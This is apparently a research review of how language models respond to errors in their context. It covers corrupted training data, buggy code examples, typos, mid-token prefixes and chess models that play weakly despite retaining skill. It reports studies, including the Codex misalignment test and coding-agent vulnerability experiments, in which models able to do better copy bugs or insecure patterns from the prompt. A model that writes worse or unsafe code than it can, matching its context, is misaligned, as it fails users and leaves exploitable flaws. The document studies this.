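Allen-Zhu and Li mention that LLaMA-30B, a base model trained on ordinary text, also tends to make grammar mistakes, including new ones, when the prompt contains grammar mistakes and the temperature is high. They give no figures. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) provides some evidence from real programs. It found that an error in the existing code made the same type of error 7 to 200 times more likely in the completion.

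No study seems to have directly repeated the whole experiment on natural language, which would involve training one model on clean prose and another on damaged prose, then sampling free continuations from both at several temperatures. Later studies cover parts of it.

Several of them add noise to natural training text but test the model on clean text. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained a GPT-2 model on web pages and replaced up to half of the tokens it had to predict with random ones. The loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. They describe this increase as modest, although it means that the geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about half. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) also uses the loss on clean text as its main measure.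 Such tests measure how much noise in training worsens predictions after good prefixes, but not whether it improves them after bad ones.

*DSL-LLaDA* (2026) tests damaged natural text with diffusion language models, which fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The researchers hid 30% of the tokens, replaced some of the visible ones with random tokens, and measured how often the models recovered the hidden ones. When half of the visible tokens were random, models trained with noisy context recovered 23–30%, and models trained only with gaps recovered about 12%. More training did not help one of the gap-only models, so the noise itself made the difference, which agrees well with the grammar experiment. However, when the researchers substituted words that changed the meaning or the facts, their main model tended to leave them uncorrected.

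*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) used both ordinary questions and an artificial task, which was to predict the next number in sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. A small model trained only on correct sequences still got half of the answers right when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. That is much better than the 30% in the grammar experiment, where the damage was lighter. But the number task requires only one token, and the whole sequence follows the same simple rule, so a model can find the rule from any undamaged stretch.

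To see how the model handled corruption, Garg and Beck ran it on a corrupted sequence and copied in its internal values from the clean version, one position at a time. In the first layer, copying at a corrupted position affected the answer about 20 times as much as copying at a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the clean positions mattered more, and in the last layers nearly all of the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The information that decides whether the model recovers therefore moves away from the damaged numbers early on.

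Further training on corrupted sequences made the model much more robust. After training with half of the numbers corrupted, its accuracy fell to half only when 90% of the numbers were corrupted, and its accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. Training with 90% corruption reduced accuracy on clean sequences to 60%. Allen-Zhu and Li could damage every training sentence without a similar loss, perhaps because most of each sentence was still correct.

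The results for language were more mixed. Garg and Beck further trained Llama-3-8B, an instruction-tuned model, on damaged questions. It improved most on questions about a given passage and less on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. They also trained a simple classifier on the internal values of five instruction-tuned models. From the earliest layers, it could tell damaged questions from clean ones almost perfectly. A mode switch would depend on this information, but the classifier's success does not prove that the models use it. Garg and Beck always took the most likely token and scored only the answers, so their tests could not have revealed a mode switch that appears only at higher temperatures.

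## Whether the model cannot do better or is matching its context

Because Allen-Zhu and Li controlled the training data, they could tell whether a model was unable to complete a damaged prefix or was matching its errors. For a model trained on the web, a researcher can't tell which from a bad continuation alone. In 2021, OpenAI proposed a way to find out and tried it on its coding model, Codex.

### The Codex test

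*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, calls a model incompetent if it cannot do what the user wants, and misaligned if it can but does not. The researchers wanted to find problems that more capable models would not outgrow. They were unsure whether a language model has intentions at all, so they replaced "intends" with conditions that someone can test. Under their definition, a model is misaligned with a user's intent if it gives answer B where the user would prefer answer A, and it is both

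- able to give A, and
- able to tell situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model counts as "able" even if the ability normally stays hidden, as long as a better prompt, a direct change to the model's internals, or further training on far less data than pretraining used brings it out. A model also counts as able if it succeeds at another task that requires the ability.

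The test used 158 short Python problems, each with a written description of a function and a set of automatic checks. The researchers wrote a subtly wrong solution to 30 of them. They then tested Codex models of various sizes on each problem, preceded by three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. One buggy solution is meant to sort the letters within each word of a sentence, so that "hello" becomes "ehllo". It uses the variable s, which holds the whole sentence, instead of i, which holds the current word, so it works only on a single word.

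Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. In some prompts the researchers added an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs, which helped only a little. From these results they argue as follows:

1. The user wants correct code.
2. Codex can write code with fewer bugs, because it does so after correct examples.
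3. Codex can tell when the user wants correct code, because a little training would enable it to detect the instruction.
4. After buggy examples, Codex writes more bugs anyway, so it is misaligned.

The researchers measured how often Codex wrote bugs, but they assumed that it could tell what the user wanted. The assumption is plausible because the instruction is a fixed line of text that a model could easily learn to recognize. But a model could recognize the line without understanding the request, and prompts without the instruction contain little evidence of what the user wants apart from the three buggy examples.

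In *Call for research on evaluating alignment*, Barnes (2021) asked other researchers to run similar tests on ordinary language, for example by putting common misconceptions before trivia questions. Barnes had worked on the Codex paper, and the post repeated that paper's definition, which drew two objections in the comments. One was that users prefer working code only if all else is equal, because they also want it to be short and clear. A model that fails to meet one of these preferences may still be balancing them as well as it can. The commenter thought the Codex example would probably survive this objection, and a mistyped variable has no obvious benefit for the user.

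The other objection is to inferring an ability from a model's success at another task. An outside observer can't be sure that the model needs that ability for the task, because it may solve the task another way. Barnes agreed that the inference requires some assumptions about what happens inside the model.

### Unfamiliar input as another explanation

According to the Codex paper, the most important difficulty with its own argument is that the buggy examples may be so unlike the training data that the model cannot write good code after reading them. Codex would then be able to write better code in general, but not after buggy examples.

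They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because the GitHub code Codex trained on includes plenty of poor code and they had designed the bugs to be common ones, such as off-by-one errors. Code with such bugs usually runs but gives a wrong answer. This is a reasonable reply, but they did not measure how familiar the prompts were. Three neatly described functions in a row that all fail must be much rarer than a single bug of this kind.

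Unfamiliar examples can lower a model's accuracy even when they contain no errors. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs in worked examples while keeping every example correct. Accuracy on the next question fell in sentiment classification, logical reasoning and maths word problems. But it fell most in smaller models, while the Codex gap was widest in larger ones, which suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main cause of the Codex result.

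The Codex test used a temperature of 0.2, which should have removed most occasional slips, as it did in the artificial grammars. If buggy examples raised the probability of a wrong token to 30% and left the right one at 70%, the wrong token would appear only about 1.4% of the time at that temperature. The gap persisted, so in some places the wrong token had probably become the most likely one, or close to it. That could happen if Codex picked up a faulty way of solving problems from the examples, or if the examples confused it.

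Looking inside a model can help separate these possibilities. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-J copies wrong labels from its examples, then tested it with all layers after the 16th switched off. With wrong examples, average accuracy over 14 datasets rose from 37.4% to 47.7%. With correct examples, it fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. GPT-J had therefore computed better answers partway through, and its later layers replaced some of them. Much of the drop in accuracy came from attention heads, the components that carry information forward from earlier tokens. Removing five heads that copied labels from the examples closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples on average.

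This is good evidence that copying caused some, but not all, of the loss. Switching off the later layers recovered about 10 of the 28 points that GPT-J had lost. It recovered less than 3 points in GPT2-XL and less than 1 in GPT-NeoX, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

### Weak play in chess

Chess is convenient for studying hidden ability because programs can judge every move and players have numerical ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million online games. The model then played against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level, which is equivalent to a rating of about 1300.

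Counting a draw as half a win, the model won 69.6% of games from the normal starting position but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. Random moves leave some positions badly lopsided, but they should favour each side about equally often, so luck alone would pull the win rate towards 50%. The fall to well below 50% shows that the model was playing worse.

Karvonen suspected that the model was predicting the moves of weak players because the game so far looked like one of theirs. To test this, he trained a classifier to tell from the model's internal values whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right about 90% of the time on ordinary games, and it labelled 99.4% of the games with random openings as low skill. The 99.4% figure is weak evidence by itself, because the classifier could only label players as low or high skill and had not been trained on such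 openings.

In a second experiment, Karvonen averaged the model's internal values over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, which gave a direction corresponding to skill. When he added a small amount of this direction to the internal values during play, the model's win rate after random openings rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position it rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%, so the change mostly restored ability that the random moves had suppressed.

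Random openings lowered the model's performance by 52.9 points, and the skill direction recovered 26.5 of them, about half. There are at least two possible explanations for the other half. The positions were unlike those in the training games, so the model may have been less able to play them well. Or the skill direction, a single average taken from the middle of ordinary games, may be too crude to restore everything. The experiment does not show how much each contributed, so matching the context and unfamiliar positions may both have lowered performance.

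In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the move a person with a given rating would make. Users choose among 11 rating bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones, with only the rating changed.

They first checked whether Maia-2 loses track of the board at low ratings. For each of 172 facts about a position, such as whether a piece is under threat, they trained a simple classifier to read the fact from the model's internal values. Average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical fact it varied by only 0.57 points between rating bands. Classifiers trained at one rating also worked well at the others.

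Next, they retrained only the last layer, which converts the internal values into a choice of move and contains 8.2% of the model's parameters. At ratings below 1200, the share of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. In another version, they trained the last layer only on internal values from the highest rating, and the share below 1200 still reached 80.0%. By the Codex definition, Maia-2 was already able to find these moves, because a small amount of retraining was enough to make it choose them.

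However, no single new layer played well in every kind of position. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate layer for each of 71 kinds, and a layer used on the wrong kind usually did worse than the original. Choosing the right layer therefore supplies some of the chess knowledge from outside the model. Another experiment strengthened internal features linked to the relevant fact instead of retraining. This raised the below-1200 figure to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for strengthening random features.

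The positions also favour a high recovery rate, because the researchers selected ones that Maia-2 gets right at a high rating. A more important limitation for studying bad context is that Maia-2 receives a label stating the player's skill, so it does not have to infer weakness from earlier blunders, and nothing in its input is corrupted. The study shows that a model can keep its knowledge while imitating a weaker player, but not that errors in the context cause it to do so. Karvonen's results suggest that they can, since his model received only the moves. Running the last-layer experiment on a language model that has just read a series of blunders would test this directly.

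### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no published rerun of the Codex test on recent models. The nearest equivalent is in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues removed a section of code from real C and C++ projects and asked coding agents to write it again. In each task, careless code would let the program read or write outside its own memory, which an attacker can exploit. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe or unsafe. Each agent tried each version of the 20 tasks five times.

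An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol wrote safe code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was safe and in 42% when the similar code was unsafe. Across five agents, including ones using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the gap averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49.

The safe version of the project contains the missing check, which the agent could also copy, so the 91% can't be taken as its ability without help. These tasks had no neutral version, but another set of 96 tasks did. In that set, three agents wrote web applications in a folder that contained secure applications, insecure applications or none. Compared with having no other applications in the folder, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. More than half of the gap between the secure and insecure conditions therefore came from the benefit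 of good examples.

Sun and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether the agents could tell good code from bad, which the Codex researchers had to assume. After an agent had written unsafe code in one of the C or C++ projects, they asked it to review its work for bugs, and it identified the specific flaw 69.9% of the time on average. In a separate copy of the conversation, they asked why it had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases it cited similar unsafe code elsewhere in the project. The reviews are the better evidence, because a model's explanation of its own output may not describe what caused it. Still, an agent that can find a bug when asked to look for bugs may not have noticed it while writing.

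*Model See, Model Do* (2026) reports a similar split when comparing buggy and repaired versions of the same code. The models consistently favoured the repaired version by one measure based on token probabilities, but often wrote the buggy one when they generated code.

Instructions helped more than they had with Codex, but again did not close the gap. When Sun and colleagues warned the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code, or reminded them to follow good security practice, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote safe code every time in the safe projects and 68% of the time in the unsafe ones. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gaps to between 39 and 55 points. *Comment Traps* (2025) found much the same with defective code that a programmer had commented out (marked so that it does not run). The coding assistants GitHub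 Copilot and Cursor wrote more defective code when the commented-out code was present, and telling them to ignore it reduced the defects by at most 21.84%.

In one control experiment, Sun and colleagues surrounded the requested web application with programs whose security flaws could not occur in it. These flaws had only small and inconsistent effects, even when the agents had instructions to follow the existing style. If insecure code made the agents perform worse in general, any flaw should have done some harm. The result also differs from the example of the careful and careless authors, in which any error makes every later error more likely. The agents seem mainly to have reused particular faulty patterns where those patterns fitted.

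Tests outside programming also find copying. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models often repeat a wrong answer suggested earlier in a conversation. But *MIR-Bench* (2025) gave 15 models many examples of a pattern, some with wrong answers, and found the models generally quite robust to the errors, probably because the correct examples still showed the pattern. Wrong examples should do more harm when they all follow the same false rule.

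### Whether greater capability removes the problem

The difference between inability and matching affects what a developer should do. If a model writes bad code because it lacks skill, a larger model with more training will usually do better. If it writes bad code because bad code tends to follow bad code, more pretraining will make it better at predicting the bad code. A larger model may also notice subtle bugs that a smaller one would miss, and then match them. The Codex researchers took the widening gap as a sign of matching and expected the problem to persist or get worse with scale. They proposed changing what the model learns to produce, for example by removing buggy code from the training data or labelling the data by quality.

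The widening gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score of a model that solves more problems can fall further. On the original problems without examples, the 300-million-parameter Codex model solved 13.2% in one attempt and the 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8%. If buggy examples made each model lose a quarter of its correct answers, the gap would be 3.3 points for the smaller model and 7.2 for the larger, more than double, although both lost the same proportion. Even after buggy examples, the larger models did better than the smaller ones.

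The Codex paper also compares models of different sizes on prompts that contained no bugs. The researchers asked for code to create encryption keys and counted clearly insecure choices, such as keys that were too short. Models of every size made these choices often, with no clear trend over a tenfold range of parameters.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested the argument about scale on newer models. Each of their 3,500 questions follows several examples of a false rule. In one case, the user presents a personal theory that the force on an object is its mass times its final speed, divided by the time taken, followed by three worked examples. The question asks for the actual average force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The false rule gives 24 newtons, but the correct answer is 8 because force depends on the change in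 speed.

The researchers counted how often a model gave the true answer, as a share of the cases in which it gave either the true answer or the one from the false rule. They also measured how well each model learns valid rules from examples. For base models from the Qwen3 family, the results were:

| Model | Learning valid rules (%) | True answer despite a false rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.9 | 27.6 |
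| Qwen3-4B | 67.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.7 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.3 | 24.1 |

Li and colleagues describe this as an overall decline with size, but the share of true answers is flat up to 8 billion parameters and falls only in one larger model. The figures are better evidence that size did not help than that it did harm. When the researchers removed the worked examples, which set a false pattern, and kept the user's statement of the theory, the share of true answers rose by about 30 points on average.

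Among much more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer 55.1% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.6%. Some of the wrong answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the request. The question asks for the actual force, but a user who sets out a theory and works through three examples could want a fourth. Li and colleagues also trained the Qwen3 models on examples with rules that applied to the question and examples with rules that did not. After this training, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the true answer 36.9% of the time, up from 24.1%, and was better at learning valid rules.

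## Typos, misspellings and half-finished words

A typo rarely leaves doubt about what the user wants, unlike a false rule or an odd line of code. It can still cause problems for a model because it changes how the text splits into tokens.

In the vocabulary of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, the word " processing" with its leading space is a single token. If the writer leaves off the last letter, " processin" becomes two tokens, " process" and "in", as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Are you going to finish that?* The model has learned separate internal values for each of these tokens, so it must work out from the pieces and the surrounding words that the writer meant "processing". *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), includes a school maths problem in which several typos raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and the model's answer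 changed from 14, which was right, to 4, a number copied from the question.

### How researchers make typos

The simplest way to simulate typos is to pick a word at random and delete, add, swap or replace a letter. Moradi and Samwald (2021) did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, choosing replacements from neighbouring keys. They also used Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, such as "florescent" for "fluorescent". BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 90.4 at sorting questions by type when the text was clean, 76 to 79 when it had random typing errors and 58.4 when it had common misspellings.

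A second approach imitates typing more closely by modelling which keys people confuse and where in a word they slip. In a third, the tester tries many typos and keeps the one that most reduces the model's chance of answering correctly. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites an example from earlier research, "libarary" for "library", and reports that such small misspellings significantly lower the scores of both small and large models.

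Results from the third approach are useful for finding out what an attacker could do, but they are a poor guide to how often typos cause wrong answers for ordinary users. Suppose a question has 50 possible typos and each has an independent 2% chance of making the model's answer wrong. A random typo causes a wrong answer 2% of the time, but a search through all 50 will find a harmful one for about 64% of questions (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

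### Human-like typos in 12 languages

For *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote MulTypo, a program that makes human-like typos in 12 languages. The user sets a typo rate. At 10%, the program makes one typo for every ten words, as follows:

1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely as a four-letter one.
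2. It picks a position in the word. It never picks the first letter, and the last is twice as likely as the second.
3. It replaces, deletes or swaps a letter (28.25% each) or inserts one (15.25%). New letters come from the keys directly to the left or right, and swaps only involve letters that a touch typist would type with different hands.
4. It halves the word's chance of being picked again, which spreads the typos out.

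MulTypo doesn't change numbers, whether written as digits or words, so a maths problem keeps its answer. To test whether the typos look natural, Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 with the same kinds of error placed without regard to keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with about 5 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic.

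The researchers then tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 in three sizes each, for a total of 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The five kinds of task were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, answering multiple-choice exam questions, solving school maths problems, and translating. The researchers added typos to the questions and the worked examples before them, but not to the instructions or the examples' answers.

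At a typo rate of 10%, the instruction-tuned models' average scores fell by 3.7% to 9.9% of their values without typos. The largest Gemma and OLMo models lost proportionally less than the smallest ones, but size made no consistent difference for Qwen. Instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models but often lost at least as many points. Giving a model more worked examples raised its scores but did not narrow the gap between its scores with and without typos.

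Zhao and colleagues found that maths suffered most and inference between sentences least. The Qwen models' average maths score fell from about 40 to 27 at a typo rate of 70%, while their inference score hardly moved at 10%. The pattern is less clear in their detailed results for one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi:

| Task | MulTypo, 10% | MulTypo, 40% | MulTypo, 70% | Random typos, 70% |
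|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Questions about a passage | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 56.2 |
| Exam questions | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 30.6 |
| School maths | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 12.0 |
| Translation | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 | 24.2 |

When the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, this model lost 12.6 points on inference and a similar 15 on maths. The inference task has three possible labels, so guessing scores about 33%. The model's lead over guessing fell from 22.5 points to 9.9, a loss of more than half. On the maths problems, where guessing almost never works, the model lost 28% of its score. Inference may therefore look robust partly because a model can still get a third of the answers right by guessing.

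The last column shows how much the method of making typos matters. The maths score was 12.0 with random typos and 38.8 with MulTypo at the same rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with human-like typos because they have seen similar ones in their training text. That is plausible, but if the random typos also hit numbers, changed quantities could explain much of the gap. With real typos from Wikipedia's edit history, the score was 16.4, but this collection also includes edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, so it is not a pure test of typos.

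The damage also depended on the language. At a typo rate of 10%, Gemma's average score rose by 2% in English and fell by 11.9% in Russian, and Qwen's fell by 17.5% in Bengali. Typos in the source text also harmed translations from English less than translations into English. The researchers describe English as consistently among the most robust languages, although Qwen's average score fell more in English (5.6%) than in French (3.3%).

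### An earlier finding that models cope well

Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*. They damaged film reviews and essays by learners of English with up to five kinds of error at once, including typos, scanning errors, and deleted or swapped words. They then compared the list of numbers a model uses to represent the damaged text with the list for the clean text. With an OpenAI model, the two lists for film reviews were 98% similar after one kind of damage and 94% similar after five. For the learners' sentences, similarity fell from 92% to 79%.

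This test measures something different from MulTypo. Two texts can have similar representations and still need different answers, as when two maths problems differ by one digit. The test also altered some texts by replacing words with their opposites. If "the film was good" and "the film was bad" have nearly identical representations, that suggests the measure misses changes in meaning, which is a weakness in a test of robustness.

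The results also varied by model. Llama 3 reached only 11% similarity on the learners' sentences after one kind of damage. Singh and colleagues describe generative models as more robust than older ones such as BERT, but in their results BERT did as well as the OpenAI model.

Their other main test asked models to correct the errors. GPT-4 set a new record on one of two standard collections, and three annotators preferred its corrections to human ones about 70% of the time. This is good evidence that the model can usually recover the intended words when asked, but it doesn't show that a model will recover them while doing another task. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model correctly works out that 500 pieces of a jigsaw are left, but gets a different number when the question contains typos such as "piecrs".

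The amount of noise differs as well. Singh and colleagues discarded any text that shared too few words with the original, whereas MulTypo damages up to 70% of words. Their strongest model was also far more capable than the open models in the MulTypo tests, so the two findings are compatible. Capable models can read most misspelled text, but typos still make them answer somewhat worse, especially when there are many.

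### Newer models and mistyped numbers

*Brittlebench* reports that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on a standard set of exam questions by roughly 2%. Zhu and colleagues found larger drops with GPT-5.4. They gave it 100 questions from each of four collections, with one wrong letter in 10% of the words. Without reasoning, its average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with neighbouring-key errors and to 85.8% with swapped letters. With reasoning set to high, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8% and 81.8% respectively.

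In these tests, reasoning did not remove the damage, but there is only weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that it makes the damage worse. The extra loss is about 5 points on 400 questions, and chance could produce a difference of that size. In the same set of tests, GPT-4o's accuracy on maths problems without step-by-step working rose from 42% to 50% when the questions had neighbouring-key errors, which shows how much results from 100 questions can vary. With the irrelevant text described earlier, by contrast, written reasoning made the answers much more stable.

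Mistyped numbers explain part of this. Zhu and colleagues allowed typos in numbers, which MulTypo does not. They tested four open models on maths problems the models had solved when clean. Swapping letters or digits made the answer wrong 77% of the time when the swaps affected a number and 33% of the time when they did not. If a swap turns 48 into 84, the right answer changes, as with the train time earlier, and the model cannot recover the original number by reasoning. The 33% is still high, so typos in ordinary words do harm too.

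Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to broken tokens. They argue that these unusual pieces draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question and also carry the wrong content. Reducing attention to the pieces lowered accuracy, by up to 31 points in maths, so the models seem to need them to reconstruct the words. But a control experiment gives this explanation little support. Llama-3.1-8B solved 64.2% of maths problems with neighbouring-key errors, 68.2% with swapped letters, and 66.2% with harmless words added to make the question equally long. Swaps at the same rate had lowered the same model's accuracy by 28 points in the main test, compared with about 1 point in the control experiment.

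Correcting the text first did not work reliably. A spelling checker recovered 30% of the loss on yes-or-no questions with neighbouring-key errors, but it made the results worse when letters were swapped because it sometimes chose a real but wrong word. It also cannot detect a mistyped number, since 84 looks as correct as 48.

### When a typo seems to raise the score

In 2026, researchers added typos to BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, and tested several Claude models on it. As the share of mistyped characters rose to 16%, accuracy fell by 9% for Opus, a large model, and rose by 22% for Haiku, a small one.

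Haiku's score rose with more typos because of how the grading program handled its responses. Haiku often wrote several separate blocks of code in one response, and the program ran only the last. With more typos, Haiku switched to a single block about 20% of the time, so the program ran the right code more often. When the researchers graded every block, the improvement vanished. Changes to the grading program alone moved Haiku's score from 31% to 53%. The researchers had first suspected that text which is harder to read made Haiku try harder, but its responses became shorter as typos increased. The improvement also did not appear on two other collections of questions or in small models from other companies.

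The same problem can make typos look more harmful than they are. When Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B repair the text before answering, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 73% to 13%. They attribute the drop to the model rewriting the passages during the repair. But a model guessing without the relevant facts should get about half of such questions right, so many of its responses may have contained no answer that the grading program could recognise. Testers can avoid this confusion by counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

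The group that tested Haiku estimates that people mistype about 3% of characters. At that rate, about one five-letter word in seven contains an error, so only the lowest of MulTypo's error rates, 10% of words, is realistic.

### Messages from patients

A small loss of accuracy could matter a great deal when a language model reads patients' messages to a clinic. Many people write these messages on a phone, while ill or in a second language. According to *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), language models handle slang and typos better than earlier systems did, but they can misinterpret rare dialect phrases and give too much weight to irrelevant details in a patient's story.

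*The medium is the message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) studies how non-clinical information shapes models' clinical decisions. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares the decisions of people and models when a change leaves the clinical content alone. Such comparisons are more informative here than exam scores because they show whether the same symptoms lead to the same advice. The results on mistyped numbers suggest a separate danger. A patient who types a dose of 51 mg instead of 15 has changed the clinical content, and a model can notice only if the dose is implausible or the rest of the message contradicts it.

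### Typos before a continuation

In all the tests so far, the model answers a question, translates or corrects a text. There is much less evidence about auto-completion, where the model continues the text itself. In the closest of Zhu and colleagues' tests to auto-completion, the model reads the start of a description and chooses the best of four endings. With neighbouring-key errors in 10% of the words, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 69.3%. GPT-5.4 without reasoning fell from 83% to 77%, but scored 86% with swapped letters.

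Having a model choose an ending tests whether it has followed the description, but not whether typos in the prefix lead to more typos in the continuation. The experiments with artificial grammars suggest that they would for a model sampling at a temperature of 1. Testing this would require letting the models write freely and counting the misspellings.

### Prefixes that stop inside a word

Auto-completion can also fail when the user has made no error. If a user types "natural language processin" and pauses, the next letter is obviously "g", but Xu and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 gives it a probability of only 0.2%. In the training text, the full word was always the single token " processing", so "g" never followed the two tokens " process" and "in". Those two tokens are therefore evidence that the word is something else.

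The low probability therefore reflects the training data accurately but doesn't help the user. Here too, the model is matching its context, in this case the way the software split the text. Larger models should learn this pattern at least as well as smaller ones, and in Xu and colleagues' tests they performed no better than smaller models and often worse. Models can often understand correctly spelled words that are split into unusual pieces, so the difficulty is in writing the missing piece.

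A space at the end of the prompt has a similar effect. Most English word tokens include the space before the word, so after "So long and thanks for" the most likely next token is " all". If the user has already typed the space, the model has to produce "all" without one, which is rare in training data after a separate space token. Chat assistants mostly avoid the problem because a special marker separates the user's message from the reply.

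In English prose, a user can also avoid ending a prompt inside a token by stopping at the end of a word, before the space. This does not work in code or in languages without spaces. In Chinese, 14% to 25% of word endings fall inside a token, depending on the model. In code, more than half of the positions after a punctuation mark fall inside a token for six of the seven vocabularies that Xu and colleagues examined. For example, "():" can be one token, so a programmer who stops after "def main()" has stopped in the middle of a token.

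Xu and colleagues measured the harm by asking models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and giving them the beginning of the repetition. When that beginning ended at a token boundary, Qwen3-32B continued correctly 94% of the time in Chinese, 89% in German and 88% in code. When it ended at a natural boundary inside a token, accuracy was 15%, 16% and 5%. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 61 to 96 percentage points.

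### Repair by matching characters

Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a repair in *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion*. It works without retraining the model:

1. The software removes the last few tokens from the prefix, three by default, and remembers their characters.
2. The model predicts the next token from the shortened prefix. The software sets the probability of every token that conflicts with the remembered characters to zero.
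3. The model picks one of the remaining tokens, and the software crosses off the characters that it covers.
4. When no remembered characters are left, the model continues as usual.

In one example, a programmer has typed "re" inside a function that should find the three largest numbers in a list. Without the repair, the model treats "re" as a variable name and starts to build a list. The repair lets the model produce the token "return" instead and finish the function in one line.

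StarCoder, an open coding model, wrote Python programs that passed their tests 30% of the time when the prefix stopped inside a word. The repair raised this to 57%. Deleting the half-finished word gave 53%, so without the repair, the model did worse with the extra letters than without them, even though they were correct. When the prefix ended in the spaces that indent a line of Python, the repair raised the pass rate from 17% to 43%. It also helped with prose, raising LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the next word of Wikipedia text from 10.9% to 19.4% when the prefix ended in part of a word.

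The problem can also distort ordinary tests. StarCoder's vocabulary often joins a line break to the spaces after it, so a prompt that ends in a line break stops inside a token. On standard Python tasks with such prompts, StarCoder passed 7.5% without the repair and 42.5% with it. Someone comparing models could mistake this fault in the prompt for poor programming skill.

Going back a fixed number of tokens is a rule of thumb, because the number that needs removing isn't known in advance. Xu and colleagues tested a version that goes back one token, which reached 99% in Chinese and 94% in code but only 83% in German. They also tested ByteSampler, which considers every sequence of tokens that could begin with the user's text. It reached 100% in all three and needed only about one extra run of the model per completion.

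Matching characters works only if the user typed them correctly. If a programmer types "retr" and means "return", the software will rule out "return" and may offer "retrieve" instead. To handle typos in the last word, a completion tool must be able to change letters the user has already typed.

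## Bugs in unfinished code

A tool that can only add text at the cursor must keep any bugs the user has already written, just as it must keep typos. Bugs are also harder to identify than typos, because a misspelled word is usually wrong whatever follows it, while a line of unfinished code may be right or wrong depending on lines that nobody has written yet.

### Why a tool cannot simply repair the code first

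In the main early study, Dinh and colleagues consider a correct program for a described task, split into a prefix and an ending. They define a potential bug as a small edit to the prefix that makes the program fail if the ending stays the same.

In the bank account function described earlier, which checks for overdrafts, the edit changes "balance += op" to "balance -= op". The table shows what the function returns for two deposits, [1, 2], and for a list that does overdraw the account, [1, 2, −4, 5]:

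| Line that updates the balance | Condition for returning True | Result for [1, 2] | Result for [1, 2, −4, 5] | Correct program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| balance += op | balance < 0 | False | True | Yes |
| balance += op | balance > 0 | True | True | No |
| balance -= op | balance < 0 | True | True | No |
| balance -= op | balance > 0 | False | True | Yes |

Each version of the first line is correct with one ending and wrong with the other, so a repair program that receives only the first line has no definite error to fix. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) similarly treats a code fragment as a range of possible programs, and attributes many apparent false alarms in code analysis to different assumptions about the missing part.

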